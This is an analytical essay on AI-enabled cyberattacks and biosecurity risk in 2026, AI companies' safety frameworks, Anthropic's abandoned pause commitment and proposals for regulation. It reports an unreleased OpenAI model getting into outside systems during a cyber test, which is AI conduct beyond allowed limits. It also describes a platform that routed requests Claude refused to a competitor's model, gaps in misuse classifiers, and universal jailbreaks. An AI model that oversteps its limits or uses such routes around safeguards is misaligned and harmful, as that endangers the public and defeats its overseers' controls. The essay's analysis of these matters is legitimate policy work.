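Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word for its abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their results as some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing in 2023. Outsiders have rarely checked claims about biological weapons this directly.

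Holding the model back presumably cost Anthropic sales, though a government's finding that a product is exceptionally powerful is good publicity. Anthropic has also withheld its successor, Mythos 5, from the general public.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

There were signs of trouble before the autumn. In August researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). (The attack on Hugging Face that month was a different kind of event, because no person had ordered it.)

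On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, predicted an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

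Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The report is compatible with Horne's statement, which was about the flood of newly discovered flaws, because the attackers were mostly using old ones.

The NCSC blamed software that directs AI agents through an attack. People had written much of this software to test their own defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing "new or novel" in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and judged that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that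 this might not last. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

One such tool was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. On 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Critical infrastructure includes power and water supplies, so this is closer to what Altman feared, although targeting a power company is much easier than cutting off the power.

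Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Nippon.com links many of the breaches to AI, but the total does not separate these from the rest. The total may also exaggerate the rise in attacks, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

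The NCSC's verdict that the attacks were not novel applies to what attackers did with cheap tools that autumn, but the best models could do more. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, although its builders had planted no flaw for them to find. A test is still easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI wrote in July that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

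### What the companies' own reports record

AI companies see some misuse that governments don't. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company had detected in September. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage to a network of fake dating apps.

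In one case, a group whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage used Claude at every stage of its operations. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another, criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters collective stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of the criminals, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

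Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, while the NCSC's view is that the tools offer typical attackers nothing new. The two claims are mostly about different things. A competent criminal could already carry out each step of these attacks, but carrying out all the steps against many victims at once used to require a team. In several of Anthropic's cases, one person with AI did it.

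In the five biological cases, by contrast, the users were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One case began when a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

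Safeguards worked better against a researcher planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which gave mainly clerical help with data and planning. But Claude Opus 5 took only about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

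The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. All these findings are useful evidence that trained scientists in such institutions want American AI and will evade controls to get it, but we can learn very little from them about the untrained loner in Amodei's argument.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is growing. The company could also report only the cases it noticed. The chikungunya platform reached Claude partly through a service that keeps no record of conversations, so Anthropic could not read much of what the platform's users asked. Anthropic found no hacking with its Mythos models or with Fable, another of its strongest model lines. Good safeguards could explain that, as could restricted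 access or a failure to detect misuse.

In the report, "uplift" means the investigators' judgement of how much faster, wider and deeper Claude made an attack. The investigators had no comparison group, and attackers without Claude might have done nearly as well with another model. Such reports also leave out what people do with open models.

Anthropic's interests also matter in judging the report. WDBO notes that the company published it while planning to sell shares, and two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over the industry's conduct. The report concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which Anthropic is well placed to sell. But a company gains little from telling investors that criminals used its product to get into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records,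 and the published details should help rivals spot the same people.

### The least guarded model that is good enough

The chikungunya platform shows the limits of one company's restraint. Claude refused the request, so the developer sent it elsewhere. Even if most companies guard their models carefully, an attacker needs access to only one capable enough model with weaker safeguards.

Open-weight models limit how long safeguards on closed models can delay misuse. If an open model can do something dangerous L months after a closed model can, safeguards on the closed model delay misuse of that capability by at most about L months. The delay is shorter if attackers get round the safeguards or buy stolen access.

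AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October in its collection *Open-weight models*. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in May, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a lag of about three months in December.

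The last column of the table adds each lag to April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag | Date when open models would catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months | July 2026 |

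These dates are probably too early for Mythos Preview. Raschka compared open models with the best publicly available closed models, which excludes Mythos. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat April's unusually large jumps. The leading open model in Epoch AI's comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was announced in August. If the lag is counted back from that date, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February.

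Withholding a model may even lengthen the lag. Anthropic says that seven labs in China covertly used Claude's answers to train their own models, but that it saw no such attempts with the Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) argued that open models had improved so much that it no longer mattered whether Mythos was restricted. He was right about the attacks of that autumn. Keeping Mythos Preview private could not have prevented them, because they exploited familiar weaknesses and cheap open models were good enough. But his conclusion was premature for attacks that need a much stronger model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June and probably the best open model for cyber tasks at the time, was still significantly less capable than the strongest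 closed American models.

Attackers face few obstacles once an open model is capable enough. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 risky cyber and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Running an attack is also cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that the same amount of computing would cost $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

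Makers of open models can show restraint too. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights to complete safety work. Delaying the release of an open model matters more than delaying a closed one, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

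How much a few months help defenders depends on how they use the time, because a software fix protects only the users who have installed it. In October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

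### How far the lesson carries over to biology

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that after the cyber risks of Mythos, biological risks "may soon follow". He may be right about what models will know. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too. But AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and a model that knows enough to be useful may still not give an attacker enough help.

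An AI system can do almost all the work of a cyberattack itself, but a biological attack requires someone to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory, where most novices using AI failed in the 2025 trial. The countdown may already have started for trained scientists, but it may not have started for untrained people, because no model has publicly been shown to be good enough.

The motives for cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ. Stealing payment cards is profitable, and states have always wanted one another's secrets, so criminals and states quickly took up tools that made these attacks easier. Hardly anyone profits from a pandemic. The autumn attacks confirm that people who already want to attack will do so more often when it becomes easy, but they don't show how many people want to cause mass death, which is the number missing from Amodei's argument.

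Defenders in cybersecurity also learn from frequent small attacks. The NCSC could watch what happened from September, describe it in November and tell organisations what to fix. Defenders against engineered pathogens have no such series of small attacks to learn from, and a few months' warning helps them less because vaccines take longer than software fixes.

A short delay could still be worth more in biology, because the possible loss is so large. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an unguarded model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will kill a million people. That is 1,000 deaths a year on average, so keeping the model out of reach for six months would save about 500 lives on average, even if nobody used the time to prepare. Given the least-guarded-model argument, any preparation should probably focus on defenses that work whichever model an attacker has used, such as screening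 DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, just as installing security fixes does for computers.

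## Company safety rules and the pressure of competitors

Companies that warn about biological weapons also have to decide when one of their own models is too dangerous to sell without extra protection. They write the rules for this decision in advance, in their safety frameworks. Following these rules can cost a company money or slow it down, and the pressure to loosen them grows when a rival does not follow similar ones.

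### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework defines a danger threshold, how to test whether a model has reached it, the safeguards such a model needs, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) borrowed numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

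Anthropic would test for level 3 every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and the model would still be below the real threshold.

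A level 3 model needed strong protection against theft, and experts who tried hard to get dangerous help from it had to fail. If Anthropic could not meet these standards in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written after the British government had called for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

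OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI says it will then halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

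OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, because the fact that a rival's model is dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be. That ruled out the excuse that a new model adds little to what rivals already sell.

But the companies write these rules, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves. After a year under its policy, Anthropic reported several small failures, including finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests. Anthropic (2026) lists these failures in its history of the policy, along with the changes that followed. The company extended the time between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the sixfold margin because it could not measure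 one reliably. Both changes are defensible, since a rushed test may miss something and a margin that nobody can measure gives no protection, but they also made the policy easier to follow.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, its first use of them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. It also reports that some outside testers had found the model different in kind from any they had tested before.

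Anthropic felt that it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such a weapon, because the model was too close to the threshold. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Anthropic's own policy gave it less choice about applying level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 than it implied by presenting the decision as voluntary caution. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not shown to be well below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so it had to add the safeguards or postpone the launch. It had been preparing level 3 measures since 2023, and after releasing Claude 3.7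 Sonnet it decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. This is good evidence that the policy affected what the company did, because it made Anthropic build the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

The most important addition was a set of classifiers, AI models trained to block dangerous exchanges. To train them, Anthropic described forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long series of useful answers rather than single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, because its advisers thought an attacker would need help over a long period.

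To get such a series of answers, an attacker would typically need a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past all of a model's protections. Anthropic offered rewards for reporting one, monitored public forums and black markets for others, and planned to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one. Scientists at organisations it had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

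Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would have to copy them slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

Testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked against these protections, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes for them. In 2023 it had said it would not release a level 3 model until thorough testing "finds no risk of catastrophe". By 2025 the policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which is more realistic but also easier to satisfy. On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves it had to guard against. It reasoned that many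 people were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through a stolen copy. That may well be right, but it was awkward for Anthropic to relax the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High for biology as a precaution, which it had not done with any earlier model.

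OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and ran classifiers and other automated monitors continuously, according to an announcement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. It also sent suspicious requests to experts for review. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible." OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company took the same approach to that model soon afterwards.

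The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, recommended this caution to other developers in *Risky Business*. A reviewer in *ChatGPT Agent* was less impressed and wanted OpenAI to say whether it had put in place the protection against theft that its framework requires for a High model. The reviewer added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it.

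Both companies deserve credit for adding safeguards before they had proof of danger. But each could add them and still sell its model, so these decisions are weaker evidence of what either company would do if the safeguards were a year away and a rival was about to launch.

### What classifiers cost

Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running a trained model to answer customers' requests) on some of Anthropic's models.

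Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue from its models and spends $10 billion a year on inference. If classifiers account for 5% of that spending, they cost $500 million a year. Without them, the company could cut its prices by 2.5% and make the same profit. If its yearly profit was $1 billion, it could instead keep its prices and increase its profit by half.

Amodei worries that the money saved by removing classifiers will create a prisoner's dilemma. Some companies have never installed them, and when he wrote in January 2026, nothing required the others to keep theirs. A company that removed its classifiers would save money immediately, while the added risk would fall mostly on people outside the company. Its rivals would then have to accept lower profits or remove their classifiers too.

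The 5% also leaves out lost customers. Anthropic accepts that classifiers will sometimes block legitimate requests, and a biologist whose work they interrupt may switch to a competitor. The platform in the chikungunya case switched automatically.

Companies also have reasons to keep classifiers. A company that removed them would look terrible if someone then used its model in an attack, and large corporate customers may prefer a supplier that seems careful. Amodei says the problem may develop over time, and he does not name any company that has removed its classifiers to save money. A 5% saving is probably too small to tempt a profitable company with a reputation to protect, though it could matter to one that is losing money and competing mainly on price.

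### What companies say about careless rivals

In 2023 Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions because of someone else's behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition did not qualify. Before loosening them, Anthropic would consult governments, and it would explain its reasons to the public as far as possible.

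Other companies' commitments were more flexible. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some protections benefit society much less unless every developer of comparable models uses them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that applies if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself, but only after rigorously confirming that the rival had done this and judging that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

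According to Fortune (2025), the clause meant that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause leaves that possibility open, but it only allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, not to abandon them.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound for a single company. If anyone can download an unguarded model that is good at virology, strict safeguards on an equally good model protect few people while inconveniencing many users. But several companies can reason this way at once, and their small additions to the risk accumulate. Requiring a company to keep stronger safeguards than its careless rival does not help much if that rival has none.

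OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it does not fully specify how much assurance OpenAI needs.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In March 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

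An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make safety commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for easing its restrictions.

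Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change. The company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests turned out to be too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

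The federal government was prioritising competitiveness and growth over safety. Future models might also need safeguards that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by writing easy requirements for the higher safety levels, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

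Anthropic's main argument for giving up its promise to pause is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The argument is coherent and fits the prisoner's dilemma well. But it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, which any company could say about itself. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that competitors would eventually make it too damaging to keep.

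### What remained

The revision changed Anthropic's rules on biological misuse less than the headlines suggested. Whatever its rivals do, the company still plans to maintain or improve its safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for all developers is wider for models that could help expert teams create new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. It thinks all developers of such models should be able to withstand even well-staffed, well-funded attackers. For its own models, it plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on early detection. Anthropic revised the definition of this higher threshold in May 2026, not long before it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below it. It said the new wording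 tracked the danger better. That may be true, but a threshold is less reassuring when the company it applies to can change it.

The company now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It publicly grades itself on a list of safety goals, though it does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic also made some promises that depend on competitors. The first two rows of the table apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. The last row describes a situation for which Anthropic made no specific promise.

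| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
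| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | Nothing beyond its general plans | No promise |

A promise is most needed in the last situation, because competition puts the most pressure on safety there. That situation is also the most likely of the four if the race stays close. Even the first two promises depend on Anthropic having strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, and the company admits that it will often lack this information.

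### Did the promise ever bind?

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some also concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were not worth "the paper that they were never printed on". A promise to pause is meant to remove the option of racing when racing becomes tempting. Critics say that a promise that lapses as soon as competitors get close never bound the company.

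In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider defends the change. The insider argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider also acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon.

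Readers of the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had good reason to expect firmer limits than they got, even though the board could always change the policy. Anthropic had put its commitment to pause in bold type, described the level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints", and given a reckless rogue state as its example of a reason to loosen them.

Still, the critics go too far if they mean that the promise had no effect. Without it, Anthropic might not have had classifiers ready for Opus 4, and it has paid for them ever since. The policy worked while following it took a few percent of the company's computing. Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it meant giving up its place in the race, so nobody will find out whether it would have done so. A long pause would have been extremely expensive, given what Anthropic owes for computing.

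In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification is little evidence of what Anthropic would do.

A company can sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the halt would last while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and revised its framework. But an embarrassing failure in its own systems gave OpenAI a selfish reason to stop. It would have less reason to pause over a biological risk that fell mainly on other people.

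### Evidence for a race to the top

Amodei describes how the race to the top works in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, but he has a strong interest in believing it and gives no examples that anyone could check.

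The companies' documents are better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Another footnote says that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies rarely credit their competitors, so these footnotes are fairly convincing. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT Agent a precautionary risk classification and used classifiers with it, two months after Anthropic had done the same for Opus 4.

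This does not prove that Anthropic's example caused the change. Anthropic based its policy on an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing, and also drew on proposals from governments. The other companies could have taken the idea from the same sources. OpenAI may have adopted biological safeguards in July 2025 simply because its models had become good enough at biology to need them.

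Weaker commitments spread too. By April 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made some of their protections depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic had once refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, but it adopted a similar condition ten months later. Zvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot keep. Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the most careful company is ahead, but that this company speeds up the others by staying ahead.

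The practices that spread most easily were fairly undemanding, such as publishing a framework, writing reports and running classifiers. Anthropic's broad promise to pause was potentially the most demanding part of its policy, and no leading rival copied that promise before Anthropic dropped it. OpenAI came closest by promising to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

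Some of the less burdensome practices are no longer voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Developers of frontier models there now have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This makes it harder for a company to drop its framework quietly when a competitor gets ahead, although having to publish safety rules does not by itself make them strict.

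## Asking Congress for rules, and the charge of self-interest

The state laws that make companies publish safety frameworks set few requirements for how strict those frameworks must be. In June 2026 Amodei asked Congress for further rules in two appeals. He and other technology leaders signed an open letter about synthetic DNA, whose proposal would mainly burden the companies that make it. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory outside testing of AI models and a government power to block their release, which would burden AI companies, including his own.

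### The letter about synthetic DNA

Scientists routinely buy DNA online by sending a supplier the genetic sequence they want. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier first checks the order for dangerous sequences and makes sure the customer is legitimate. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), organised the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), which appeared on 3 June. The signatories ask Congress to use its current session to make screening compulsory, including for makers of DNA-printing machines. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that slipped through.

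The letter had 69 signatories when it came out, according to NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology. Besides the AI executives, the signatories included the heads of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and Richard Danzig, who had led the research on Aum Shinrikyo. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known sceptic of grand claims about AI, also signed.

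Kapoor could sign because the letter makes a modest claim about AI. The signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" but see a "real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons. They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that someone shares Amodei's fears. Three weeks later Senator Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman in 2023, quoted the "real possibility" passage in a letter to the White House science office.

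A test led by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who also signed, is better evidence that voluntary screening has failed. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told senators that thousands of skilled people could already make infectious viruses from DNA they can buy.

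The fragments are not a virus, and a buyer would still need laboratory skill to do anything with them. But Esvelt points out in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that some of the suppliers that filled the order did screen their customers' orders, so a law that only required screening might achieve little. The law would also have to set a standard for screening, and someone would have to test whether suppliers met it. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by another signatory in The Scientist, also calls for audits and penalties. An attacker may need only one careless supplier, just as they may need only one poorly guarded AI model.

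American law still has no general requirement to screen DNA orders. It restricts who may possess the most dangerous viruses, and a federal advisory board was already examining the problem of made-to-order DNA in 2006, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the executive branch now has a screening policy for federally funded science, but Congress has yet to cover other buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would cover them by requiring suppliers to screen customers and orders and keep records, according to Williams (2026) in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. California is considering a similar bill.

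A national law could have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that such economic incentives, rather than diplomacy between governments, may lead suppliers around the world to adopt screening. The law would not apply to a supplier that sells nothing to Americans.

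Quartz (2026) reports that opponents consider it subjective to decide which sequences are dangerous and say compliance could burden small companies. The second objection is a version of the regulatory capture charge, since Twist and Ansa already screen and a law would raise the costs of competitors that don't. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent capture, and points to several free screening tools. These tools would help small suppliers, but they would still have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders.

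The AI executives gave up almost nothing by signing, because the proposed rule doesn't apply to AI models. The rule can still be useful, since screening also works against attackers who use open-weight models. But signing doesn't show whether the executives would accept limits on their own companies.

### Amodei's proposal for AI companies

Amodei's essay is a better test. He had previously favoured transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. By June 2026 he thought Claude Mythos Preview had settled the question. He compared AI models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they are unsafe. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research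 that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its Advanced AI Framework. A company would be covered if it met two conditions. It would have to develop models that need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and it would have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered companies would have to:

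- publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months;
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and to unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish a review;
- protect their models against theft, including by their own staff;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to keep companies from shopping around for the most lenient one. It was less definite about blocking models, and offered lawmakers options ranging from an agency that could impose restrictions itself to one that would have to sue.

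Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has outsiders review some of them, so it could meet many of these requirements with little change. The power to block a release could hurt it far more, because its models are among the most capable and would probably be among the first to cause concern. But according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Trump administration was already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" without such a law. A company facing that might prefer a law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal.

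OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had spelled out preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, in far more detail than how to measure the dangers or who would assess them. Companies can benefit from preemption immediately, while the tests and the institutions to run them would take time to build.

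### The case that Anthropic is writing rules for itself

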